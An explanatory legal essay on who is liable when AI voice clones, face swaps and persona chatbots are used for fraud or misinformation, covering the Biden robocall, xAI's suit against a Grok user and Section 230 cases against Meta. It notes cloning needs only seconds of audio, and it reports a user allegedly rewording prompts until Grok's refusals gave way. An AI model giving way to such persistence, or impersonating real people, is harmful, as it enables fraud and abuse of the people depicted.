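# Liability for fraud, impersonation and misinformation committed through AI replicas of real people

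## How AI replicas are used to deceive, and who might be liable

An AI replica is a computer-generated voice, image, video or interactive agent that people can mistake for a particular real person. Many replicas are lawful. Actors license their voices for dubbing, for example, and companies turn their own staff into synthetic presenters. But fraudsters use the same tools to pose as an employer or a relative and ask for money, and other people use them to make politicians and celebrities appear to say things they never said. The press usually calls these deceptive replicas "deepfakes". When someone suffers a loss as a result, the question of liability is whether the law requires anyone else to compensate them. Those who might be liable are the user who directed the replica, the maker of the tool, the platform that carried the output, the payment provider that moved the money and the person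 copied, if they had agreed to the replica.

Most of the law that courts apply to AI replicas is older than the technology, though legislatures have begun to add to it. *Deepfake Torts* (Kadri and West, 2025) surveys proposed and enacted deepfake laws in all 50 US states. It finds that legislators often borrow from tort law, the part of civil law that lets one person sue another for causing harm, but that tort law suits deepfakes poorly in some ways. The people who create deepfakes are often anonymous, copies spread too widely for individual lawsuits to keep up, and part of the harm falls on society at large.

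### What replicas are and how little they need

Current systems usually need three to ten seconds of speech to clone a voice, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba can do it with three seconds. The model can start speaking about a tenth of a second after it receives text, which is fast enough for a phone conversation. Its licence lets anyone download the model, alter it and build products on it.

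Very short voice samples make cloning less reliable. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen model independently in *Beyond the Benchmark*. Three listeners heard each clone beside the real recording and picked the clone as real in 27% to 36% of rounds. One of the model's two cloning modes needs both the sample and its transcript. When the researchers replaced one word in a three-word transcript, a timing test, which overcounts somewhat, flagged 65% of the resulting clips for repeated or invented words. The rate fell below 20% once the transcript passed eight words, and stayed under 1.5% for long samples. Cloning an executive or politician with an hour of speeches online therefore avoids this problem, as does using the model's other mode, which needs no transcript.

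Bad acoustics are less of an obstacle to voice cloning than they were. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a voice-similarity score of 74% for a newer model on echoing real-world recordings, compared with 63% for the openly released one, with fewer than one word in a hundred wrong.

A single model can now generate a video together with speech in a cloned voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how to modify a model that already generates video and sound together. The method adds one small layer and a little further training, after which the model can copy a speaker's voice from a short recording. Across 30 speakers, the output matched the target voice more closely than the output of five dedicated voice-cloning systems.

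A live face swap replaces the face of a person on camera while that person moves and talks. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough. The attacker feeds the altered picture into the call through a virtual camera, which is software that the video program treats as an ordinary webcam, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. People usually illustrate this threat with the $25 million Arup fraud reported in 2024. The method still has limits. In the 2026 study, the researchers had to match each performer to the impersonated face by gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch on either spoils the swap most reliably. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that a different one-photo tool needed 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-definition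 video, slightly slower than real time.

Chatbots copy a person's manner instead of their appearance. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) defines a clone as a system built from a person's data that responds to new messages as the person would and that others can interact with on a platform. The researchers made clones of six volunteers by giving GPT-4 written instructions and samples of each volunteer's conversations, with no special training of the model. The volunteers' friends then chatted with the clones.

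Who does what in building a replica matters for liability. *How to Build Digital Humans?* (Zielonka, Kirschstein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of three-dimensional avatars, divides the work into stages. The system's builder first trains a general model of human appearance, once and at great expense. The end user then supplies images of a particular person, sometimes only one, and gets an avatar of that person, which somebody then animates. The survey treats the finished avatar as a function that turns a control signal into a picture. The signal sets expression, pose and camera angle, but not identity. Voice tools divide the work the same way, with text in place of the control signal. The maker trains the model without knowing whom it will copy, the user chooses the person, and what the replica says comes from the user or other software.

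### What the loss figures count

The main official totals for 2025 cover more than AI replicas. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, recorded $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams, but that figure includes every kind of impersonation, such as fake text messages about unpaid road tolls. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, has an "AI related" label, but analysts apply it to any complaint that mentions AI.

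| Category | Reported losses, 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| FTC: imposter scams | $3.5 billion | All impersonation; AI not separated |
| FBI: AI-related complaints | $893 million (22,364 complaints) | Any complaint that mentions AI, with or without a replica |
| FBI: business email compromise | $3.05 billion (24,768 complaints) | All such fraud; $30.3 million (135 complaints) mentions AI |
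| FBI: "distress" scams | Over $5 million | Callers who pose as a relative in trouble, with a cloned voice |

The FBI's $893 million is the best available figure for AI in fraud, but it is a poor measure of replicas because about $632 million of it comes from investment scams, where fraudsters use AI to write thousands of chat messages as well as to fake celebrity endorsements. It also leaves out victims who never suspected a clone, and the FBI notes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. All of these totals exclude unreported fraud. An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review that reported losses are a fraction of actual ones (*Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). The "distress" figure, which is small, comes closest to a count of voice replicas alone.

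The FBI uses the category "business email compromise" for frauds that trick a company into wiring money, whether by email, phone or virtual meeting. The average loss in complaints that mention AI is about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the category as a whole, but with only 135 such complaints, a few large thefts could skew the average.

In Britain, by contrast, losses to executive impersonation fell in 2025. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade body UK Finance, puts losses to "CEO scams", in which the fraudster poses as a senior executive, usually by email, at £5.6 million across 197 cases, down 53%. Losses to all payments that customers were tricked into making rose 19% to £576 million. UK Finance classifies these scams by the story told to the victim and does not separate out those that used AI. It credits the fall to bank controls and customer education.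 Cloned voices may be making individual frauds more convincing, but they have not yet led to a surge in successful executive impersonation in Britain.

### An invented case and its parties

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the parties involved. A fraudster feeds a recording of a finance chief's conference talk into a commercial voice-cloning tool. The fraudster then calls a clerk in the company's accounts department, sounding exactly like the finance chief, and asks for two urgent payments. The clerk sends $400,000 in two transfers. The company recovers $60,000 and loses the remaining $340,000.

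A recovery of 15% is not unusually low. Victims of CEO scams in UK Finance's data got back 20% of their losses in 2025. Banks froze a larger share, 58%, in the 3,900 thefts that the FBI pursued through its rapid-freeze process, but somebody had reported those cases with usable transaction details, and the frozen money still has to be returned to the victims.

The first party in the chain is the person copied, here the finance chief, whose public remarks supplied the material for the clone. The maker is the company that sells the cloning tool, and the user is the caller. A platform carries or advertises material supplied by others. It has no obvious part in an ordinary phone call, but it would be central if the same voice had appeared in a video advertisement. The payment providers are the defrauded company's bank, which sent the money, and the banks that received it. The transfers count as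 authorised payments because the clerk ordered them, even though the clerk was tricked. Payment law generally gives victims less protection for authorised payments than for those a thief makes without the customer's involvement. The last party is the defrauded company, which bears the loss although the clerk believed the voice.

One firm can have several of these roles. Liu and colleagues recount that Meta introduced chatbots with the personas of celebrities such as Tom Brady and Snoop Dogg in 2023. Meta built the system, directed the personas and ran the platform where people encountered them.

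The finance chief is a victim too. In a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Schiffrin and Marwick distinguish the financial losses of people who are defrauded from the damage to the reputations of those impersonated, and add a wider harm to public trust. In court, the company wants its $340,000 back. The finance chief has lost no money and may want the clone deleted, a public correction, or compensation for the use of their voice in the fraud. Their interests can even conflict, for instance if the company accuses the finance chief of having made the call.

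### The legal concepts

In US civil law, fraud requires a false statement about something that matters to the listener's decision. The speaker must know the statement is false or be reckless about its truth, which the law calls scienter, and must intend the listener to act on it. The listener must have relied on the statement with some justification and lost something as a result. A claim against the caller in the invented case meets all these requirements. The maker and the banks told the clerk nothing, so the company needs another basis for a claim against them.

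Negligence is the usual candidate because it requires no dishonesty. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused the damage. The duty is generally the difficult part to establish, because courts hesitate to make one party responsible for a stranger's crime, or for purely financial harm that involves no injury to a person or property. Voice-clone fraud usually raises both problems.

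Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. The defect may be a manufacturing error, a poor design or a missing warning. The doctrine developed for physical goods and physical injuries, so anyone suing the seller of a cloning tool has to show that software counts as a product and that the doctrine covers financial loss.

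Secondary liability applies to someone who helps or induces another person to commit a wrong, but merely being useful to the wrongdoer is not enough. In most US states, a claimant who alleges assistance with fraud must prove that the helper actually knew of the fraud and substantially assisted it.

The person copied has two further claims, defamation and violation of the right of publicity. Defamation covers a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that reaches at least one other person and damages the subject's reputation. In the United States, a private person must normally prove at least carelessness about the truth, and a public figure must prove knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard. A replica that appears to confess to a crime could easily qualify. A request to pay an invoice probably would not, since it hardly lowers anyone's opinion of the finance chief. The right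 of publicity guards against the unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Is This Real?* (2026). It therefore suits a fake endorsement better than a private phone call, although a court might interpret "commercial" broadly enough to cover thieves, since they also seek money.

Agency law determines when one person (the agent) can bind another (the principal). The principal is bound if they instructed the agent to act (actual authority), or if their own conduct led others reasonably to believe that the agent had authority (apparent authority). The finance chief in the invented case is protected because the caller alone created the appearance of authority. Giving a conference talk does not reasonably suggest that anyone who sounds like the speaker may instruct the accounts department. The result could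 be different if the finance chief had authorised the replica.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, affects many of these claims because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A platform can therefore often defeat a suit over a fraudulent video that a user uploaded. The protection does not cover material that the service itself created or developed, even in part, so its application to companies whose models generate the words or the voice is disputed. The statute also does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and US courts disagree on whether the intellectual property exception includes the right of publicity under state law.

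### Four uncertainties about who acted

Courts can apply these doctrines only when they know who did what. Replicas obscure that in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The user who made the call committed fraud, but often nobody knows who that person is. When the company discovers the theft, its leads are a phone number that the caller may have faked, two destination accounts that may belong to hired intermediaries, and perhaps a customer record held by the maker of the tool. If the company cannot identify the user, or finds them in a distant country with no money left, it turns to the maker and the banks, which it can locate and which have assets.

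Even when the user of a replica is identified, that person may not have chosen its words. Suppose the police trace a fraudulent call to someone who instructed a voice agent to get a clerk to make a payment, and the model composed every sentence the clerk heard. The instruction alone is damning. Responsibility is harder to assign if a fan builds a chatbot that speaks as a politician and the chatbot, unprompted, makes up a story about a bribe. Fraud and defamation both depend on what someone knew or should have known about a statement, and here no one saw the statement before it went out.

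When a replica is authorised, it may be unclear who controlled it. The finance chief might have commissioned a voice agent to answer routine staff questions, and that agent might have approved the two transfers. The finance chief's own system might have made the mistake by exceeding its instructions, or a thief might have broken into the account and used it. The clerk would hear the same thing either way, and only records of who gave the system which instructions can show which happened.

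Or there may have been no replica. Suppose the finance chief really made the call, the payments turned out to be a mistake, and the chief now blames a clone. The benefit of calling a genuine recording fake is known as the liar's dividend, and it depends only on a general awareness that cloning tools exist. The clerk, who followed a real instruction, then has to prove that the voice was real, and if nobody recorded the call, there may be little evidence beyond the phone company's logs.

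## The user of the replica should answer

The case for making the user pay begins with the user's decisions. In the hypothetical fraud, only the caller meant to deceive anyone. The caller chose which company to rob, chose to copy its finance chief, made up two urgent payments and kept the money. The maker of the cloning tool and the finance chief didn't know the call was taking place, and the banks carried out an instruction from their own customer.

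Some people conclude that liability should normally stop with the user. Mike Masnick, who writes about internet law, says in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* that users, rather than the platforms they use, should be liable for their own violations. AI companies have an obvious interest in agreeing. Elon Musk's company xAI calls its chatbot Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. Musk warned in January 2026 that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

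Fraud law also needs no special rule for replicas. It treats a lie the same way whether someone tells it with a forged letter, a phone impersonation or a cloned voice.

If the makers of replica tools had to pay for strangers' crimes, they would probably restrict those tools for everyone, including the actor who wants a licensed voice for dubbing. Shared liability could also reduce what a fraudster owes when a careless company contributed to the harm. In many US states, juries divide fault by percentage, and some defendants then owe only their own share. This risk is smaller for deliberate fraud, because many of the same states still let a victim collect the full damages from someone who caused the harm on purpose.

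### Fraud law applied to the invented call

The caller made at least two false statements, one about who was speaking and one about the payments. The caller made the first without putting it into words, by using a voice that the clerk recognised. Both were material because the clerk would not have sent $400,000 to a stranger. The caller had made the clone, so knew that the voice was false, and called only to get the clerk to act on it.

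The caller could contest only one element, reliance, perhaps by arguing that the clerk ignored a company rule requiring staff to ring back before any large transfer. But US courts generally don't let a deliberate liar escape liability by pointing to the victim's carelessness. Reliance usually counts as justified if the victim had no obvious reason to doubt the statement, so a convincing replica strengthens the claim against the person who used it. A court could award punitive damages on top of the missing $340,000.

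Prosecutors have an easier task on this point. Federal wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires both a scheme to obtain money by deception and the use of interstate communications. The scheme doesn't have to succeed, so the caller would be guilty even if the clerk had hung up.

### Impersonation crimes and the FTC's rule

Existing law already covers the theft, so new criminal statutes matter mainly in marginal cases. *Is This Real?* describes a growing number of state laws that impose civil or criminal liability for AI content that copies a person's voice or likeness. In 2025, Pennsylvania created an offence called "digital forgery", which punishes people who create or distribute a forged digital likeness with intent to defraud or injure. It is ordinarily a misdemeanour, but becomes a felony punishable by up to seven years in prison when the forgery is part of a scheme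 to defraud, coerce or steal. New Jersey passed a law the same year against deceptive audio or video made to commit another crime, with penalties that include prison and a fine of up to $30,000.

Forgery statutes like these let prosecutors act before anyone loses money. They also fit the position of the person copied better than fraud law does, because they make the misuse of the finance chief's voice part of the crime. In a fraud case, the finance chief is a witness to someone else's loss.

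In 2024 the FTC adopted a civil rule that forbids people to pose as a government body or a business, or as an official or agent of one. The caller in the invented case broke it by posing as a company's finance chief. The rule does not cover a caller who clones a grandchild's voice to ask for bail money, although the FTC can still pursue that caller under its general power over deceptive practices. The difference matters because someone who breaks a rule faces civil penalties from the first violation. Victims cannot sue under the rule.

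The FTC proposed to close the gap in the same year. *Who's Liable for Deepfakes?*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the proposal would have banned the impersonation of individuals and might also have covered companies that supply the tools. The FTC took public comments but had not adopted the proposal by early 2025.

### The cloned Biden call

The fullest public record of a replica's user comes from New Hampshire, where thousands of voters received a robocall (an automated, recorded call) in January 2024 in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the scheme from emails, subpoenaed records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it.

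At 8:57 on a Saturday morning, three days before the state's presidential primary, Kramer emailed a script to a street magician he knew who could use AI tools. The magician made two versions of the recording with software from the voice company ElevenLabs and sent them back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150. The script, which included Biden's favourite word "malarkey", told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November.

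Kramer then chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. He took it from campaign finance filings, and it belonged to the treasurer of a group urging people to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot. He gave the recording, the number and a list of likely Democratic voters to a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, and told it to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening. By 7:12 the firm had placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom put at least some of them onto the phone network. The treasurer received many calls from confused voters and spent that night and the next day correcting the message.

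Kramer neither operated the cloning software nor dialled a number, but both the FCC and a federal court treated him as responsible for the calls because he ordered them.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly transmitting false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The violation was the false phone number, and the cloned voice served as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive. The FCC didn't have to find that any voter had believed the message, because the statute doesn't require the fraud to succeed.

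The FCC proposed a separate $2 million penalty against the carrier, Lingo. In August 2024 the company settled for $1 million and promised to verify its customers' identities and caller information more carefully.

State prosecutors initially charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024). Kramer admitted organising the calls, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge before it (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The national Democratic Party had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, but the state voted early anyway, and Biden did not put his name on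 the ballot. Kramer also testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI.

The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call sued Kramer, Lingo and the two calling firms. The three companies settled, and Kramer never appeared. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge found Kramer liable under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state election laws. The judge found each voter entitled to $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under the state laws, and recommended tripling the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. In November 2025 the district judge accepted the recommendation and banned Kramer from repeating the conduct nationwide.

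### Why one call led to different results

Part of the explanation is that each law covered different conduct. The straw poll defence could matter in a trial for voter suppression, but it did not rebut a charge of transmitting a false phone number. The jurors gave no reasons, so it is unknown whether they accepted that defence or Kramer's account of his motives.

The burden of proof also differed. Prosecutors had to convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the civil claims required only that the facts be more likely true than not. The magistrate judge noted that the acquittal therefore did not block the civil suit.

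The third difference was that Kramer fought the criminal case and ignored the others. When a defendant fails to appear, a US court takes the factual allegations in the complaint as true. The outcome carries less legal weight than the League's director of legal work suggested by calling it a "critical precedent", because nobody argued Kramer's side and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. Other courts disagree on that question.

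An ordinary fraud claim would have been weak for the three voters. They all realised that the voice wasn't Biden's and voted anyway, so they had not relied on the lie. They won because the statutes set fixed damages for the call itself. The company in the invented case has a clear fraud claim and a large loss, but it doesn't know who committed the fraud.

Kramer has refused to pay either sum. He told the Associated Press that he had ignored the civil suit because a jury had already acquitted him, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The $6 million fine isn't a binding debt yet. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the FCC may issue such fines without a jury because nobody has to pay them until the Justice Department wins a trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The department has until September 2029, five years after the order, to sue. If it does,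 a jury would decide the case afresh, giving no weight to the FCC's findings.

### A maker sues its user

In July 2026 xAI tried to hold a user liable by suing Terry Harwood, of South Carolina, in federal court in Texas. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the case as one of the first in which an AI company has sued a user for generating explicit material. The case does not involve stolen money, but an AI company could use the same legal theory against a fraudster.

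The complaint alleges that between December 2025 and February 2026 Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts and had Grok turn them into sexual images. Police had arrested Harwood earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, xAI alleges that he opened accounts under false identities and, when Grok refused his requests, kept rewording them until he got around the refusals. On this account, the safeguards worked as intended and a determined user defeated them. But the safeguards may also have been weak, since persistent rewording was enough to get past them.

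xAI says that Harwood broke its terms of service. It wants damages, a declaration that he breached the terms, and an order barring him from its service for good. It also relies on an indemnity clause, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses. Grok's clause extends to claims "arising out of or in any way related to" a person's use of the service, and it mentions right-of-publicity claims specifically. If a victim sued xAI over Harwood's images and won, Harwood would have to reimburse the company. Masnick points out that no victim of Harwood's appeared to have sued xAI when it filed the case, although other people are suing the company over Grok's images. The clause also does less for the user-liability position than it seems to. An indemnity moves the cost from the maker to the user only after somebody has made the maker pay, so it presupposes that the maker might be liable.

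News outlets have reported no ruling in the Harwood case. Two rulings elsewhere suggest that a user might resist the indemnity clause by showing that they never agreed to the terms containing it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the company's terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. In October another judge reached the same conclusion about the sign-up page a subscriber had seen in March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Those disputes concerned where and how users could sue, not indemnity, and neither decision binds the Texas court.

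### Finding the user and collecting the money

In the United States, a victim who doesn't know the caller's name can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena companies that may know it. In the invented case, these would be the phone carriers, the maker of the cloning tool and the banks that received the transfers. Their records might include a payment card, an internet address or a copy of an identity document. English courts can make similar orders against businesses that were involved in the wrongdoing, even innocently.

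Courts are more cautious about identifying an anonymous person who may have been speaking lawfully, for instance by posting a parody of a politician. Two influential decisions, *Dendrite v. Doe* in New Jersey and *Doe v. Cahill* in Delaware, require claimants to try to notify the speaker and to produce evidence for their claim before a court will order the speaker identified. A company with records of two fraudulent transfers should have little trouble meeting that test.

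Investigators in New Hampshire traced the calls to Kramer, although he had assured the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false number. Every carrier knows which company handed it a call, and an industry group identified Lingo by working backwards through the carriers' records. Lingo named Life Corporation. In a subpoena response dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life named its sister company's client, Kramer.

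Kramer was unusually easy to find, however. He lived in the United States, hired established businesses, sent them written instructions and let his father pay through a traceable app. The magician later told the story to the press. Investigators also had government subpoenas and an industry tracing service, which a private company suing over one phone call would not have. A careful thief can open a cloning account with a stolen card, or download an open model and run it at home, which leaves its maker with no record of the user.

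Even when a maker holds records, investigators depend on its cooperation. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents people suing xAI, alleges that police could not act on 90% of the company's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children because xAI had left out information about the user. Plaintiffs also allege that xAI did not respond when police asked for the internet address of a man who had made thousands of images of his stepdaughter. Courts have not tested these claims. If they are accurate, a company can blame its users while making it harder for police to catch them.

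Figures on arrests are scarce. The loss totals from the FBI and UK Finance don't show how often anyone identified the offender, or how often that person was abroad. For a rough indication, xAI says in its complaint against Harwood that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the national centre, and that these led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, but the chance of catching a given offender may be different because one person can prompt many reports and arrests take time. A company that loses money to a cloned voice can hardly expect more police attention than these reports received, since they concern the sexual abuse of children, which police treat as a priority.

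Low odds of arrest weaken deterrence. A rational thief will stop only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, exceeds the gain. If the police caught one thief in 300, deterring someone who expected to keep $340,000 would take a penalty worth more than $102 million. Few if any fraudsters could pay that, and prison can make up only part of the difference.

A victim who wins in court may still be unable to collect. An American court can enter judgment against a fraudster who lives overseas, but the victim then has to persuade a court in the country where the money is to enforce it, usually after the thief has moved the money again. A judgment against a fraudster in the US generally survives bankruptcy, because the law doesn't usually cancel debts for money obtained by fraud. When victims do get money back, it tends to come from a bank that froze or refunded a payment. Similarly,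 after the Biden call, the carrier, Lingo, agreed to pay the government $1 million, even though the call's author was known, had confessed and was within reach of the courts.

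## The platform that carries the replica should answer

The invented phone call involved no platform, but many replica frauds begin with a paid advertisement. One advertisement on Facebook and Instagram appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television programme *Shark Tank*, promoting a private group that shared stock tips. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes it as bait for a "pump-and-dump", a fraud in which the organisers push up the price of a cheap stock and then sell their own shares to the people they have drawn in. The organisers may be impossible to find, but Meta, which owns both services, sold them the advertising and can afford to pay damages.

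The case for making the platform pay is based on its role in advertising. An advertiser buys an audience, and the platform's software picks the people most likely to respond. The platform also screens the advertisement, receives complaints about it and can take it down. Anya Schiffrin and the economist Joseph Stiglitz therefore argue in The Point that platforms should be responsible. Meta has records of complaints and can look for patterns across its whole network, while a viewer sees one convincing video. Schiffrin and Stiglitz reject the objection that there is too much material to check, arguing that a platform's profits grow with its volume, so it can afford to check more.

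Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, more than to scams that started through any other form of contact, according to FTC figures in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. Reported losses were largest on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, all owned by Meta. The total includes scams that began with a private message and scams that used no replica.

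### What Meta earns from scam advertisements

The best evidence about Meta's earnings comes from internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta banned a suspected advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged suspects higher prices, which it regarded as a deterrent.

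The figures are only as reliable as Meta's estimates, because Reuters did not count the advertisements itself. A Meta spokesman called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected one. He said the documents presented a selective view and user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, has since said that 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue came from scam advertisements. It omits that the original figure was a projection and included advertisements for banned goods such as illegal gambling. None of the estimates separates out advertisements that used replicas.

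The pricing policy may matter more in court than the total revenue, because a company that charges suspected fraudsters extra has already identified them as suspects. States have begun to sue over this revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state also accuses Meta of helping to create the ads.

### The case for immunity

Supporters of immunity point out that the platform didn't tell the lie. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick repeats his view that the user should be liable, and adds that victims remain free to sue that person. But victims of replica fraud can rarely find the user, so being free to sue often doesn't help them much.

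Their stronger argument is that liability would lead platforms to block lawful speech. Nobody can watch every video before it appears, and software that looks for fake endorsements will sometimes block real ones, along with news reports about scams. If a platform has to pay damages for each fraud it misses but loses almost nothing when it blocks something lawful, it will block too much. The EFF, a digital rights group, expects services under legal threat to filter posts in advance or stop hosting public discussion. In a court filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta says it never promised "the impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content.

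This argument is weaker for advertisements than for ordinary posts. A platform already screens advertisements and takes payment from advertisers. It could hold an investment advertisement for a day while it checked the advertiser's identity, without disrupting anyone's conversation.

### How Section 230 works

Before Section 230, courts had held that a service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for those it missed, so the safest policy was to remove nothing. Congress passed Section 230 partly to correct that incentive.

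Most of the leading suits against Meta are in California, where federal trial courts follow the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states. The Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) explains that a defendant invoking the statute must meet three conditions. It must provide or use an interactive computer service, which includes practically any website or app. The claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue must come from someone else. Meta easily meets the first condition, so the disputes concern the other two.

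A court decides whether a claim treats the platform as a publisher by looking at the duty the platform allegedly broke. If the platform could fulfil that duty only by monitoring other people's material, Section 230 bars the claim. A victim who argues only that Facebook should have spotted and deleted the O'Leary advertisement will therefore normally lose.

The court decides whether the information came from someone else by asking whether the platform helped to create it, and in particular whether the platform contributed materially to what made it unlawful. Writing an advertisement's false promise would be a material contribution, but providing a blank box for the advertiser's text is not.

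A platform generally doesn't become the creator of material by recommending it to users. In *Jane Doe*, a woman suing under a sex-trafficking statute argued that Instagram should have banned traffickers and that its algorithms had connected them with vulnerable users. In November 2026 the court held that Section 230 barred the trafficking claim on both theories, though it reversed another part of the dismissal. The decision relies on binding precedent but isn't binding itself.

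Plaintiffs have therefore tried two main ways around the statute. In *Calise v. Meta*, scam victims argue that the platform broke its own promise. In *Forrest v. Meta*, the person who was copied argues that the platform helped make the advertisements.

### *Calise*: a promise to act against scams

The reasoning in *Calise* would apply to celebrities and replicas, though the case involves neither. Christopher Calise, a Facebook user in Oregon, says he lost about $49 trying to buy a car-engine assembly kit advertised on the site, according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. He complained and Facebook removed the advertiser, who came back under another name. He and other users sued in 2021.

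In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar users' contract claims against Meta. The users say Meta's terms promised action against harmful material. If so, Meta's duty to keep that promise comes from the contract, not from its role as a publisher.

The law professor Eric Goldman objects that the decision lets plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by relabelling a complaint about other people's content as a breach of duty (Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*). In practice, Meta could keep its promise only by reviewing advertisements, a duty the statute stops courts from imposing directly. This case differs because Meta chose to make the promise. But Meta could also stop making it, so a victory for the users might protect later victims only until the company rewrites its terms.

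Back in the trial court, Judge Jeffrey White ruled in September 2025 that Meta's terms and community standards obliged it to act against deceptive advertisers, as Courthouse News' *Meta remains on the hook in false advertising suit* (2025) reports. He let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads* (Atkins, 2025) reports that he permanently dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn users.

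In January 2026 the trial court let Meta ask the appeals court, before any trial, whether its terms are enforceable, because judges could reasonably disagree about the question (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit*, 2026). In their brief, filed in July, the users argue that Meta cannot use a liability disclaimer in its terms to escape promises it makes in the same terms (Dinzeo, *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims*, 2026). News outlets have not reported a decision.

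Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same trial court, has already read the terms differently. In the suit over the O'Leary advertisement, he found that they forbid users to post scams but express only Meta's aspiration to prevent fraud. Meta, however, treats other parts of its terms as binding. The Consumer Federation of America is suing the company in Washington, DC, over scam advertisements. Winters (2026), writing for the federation in *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*, says Meta wants the case dismissed because account holders agreed to terms that limit where they can sue and what they can sue over.

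### *Forrest*: help in making the advertisement

The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest is suing Meta over advertisements that used his likeness to sell bogus cryptocurrency investments. He alleges that thousands of these advertisements have appeared on Facebook since 2019 and deceived thousands of people. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case and let Forrest try to prove that Meta was negligent (Stempel, Reuters, *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest's US lawsuit over scam Facebook crypto*).

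Forrest argues that Meta's software altered the advertisements to attract more attention, which would make Meta one of their creators. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling established only that this theory could overcome Section 230 if Forrest proved it. To prove it, he needs to know what the advertisements looked like when users saw them, and Meta no longer has much of that data.

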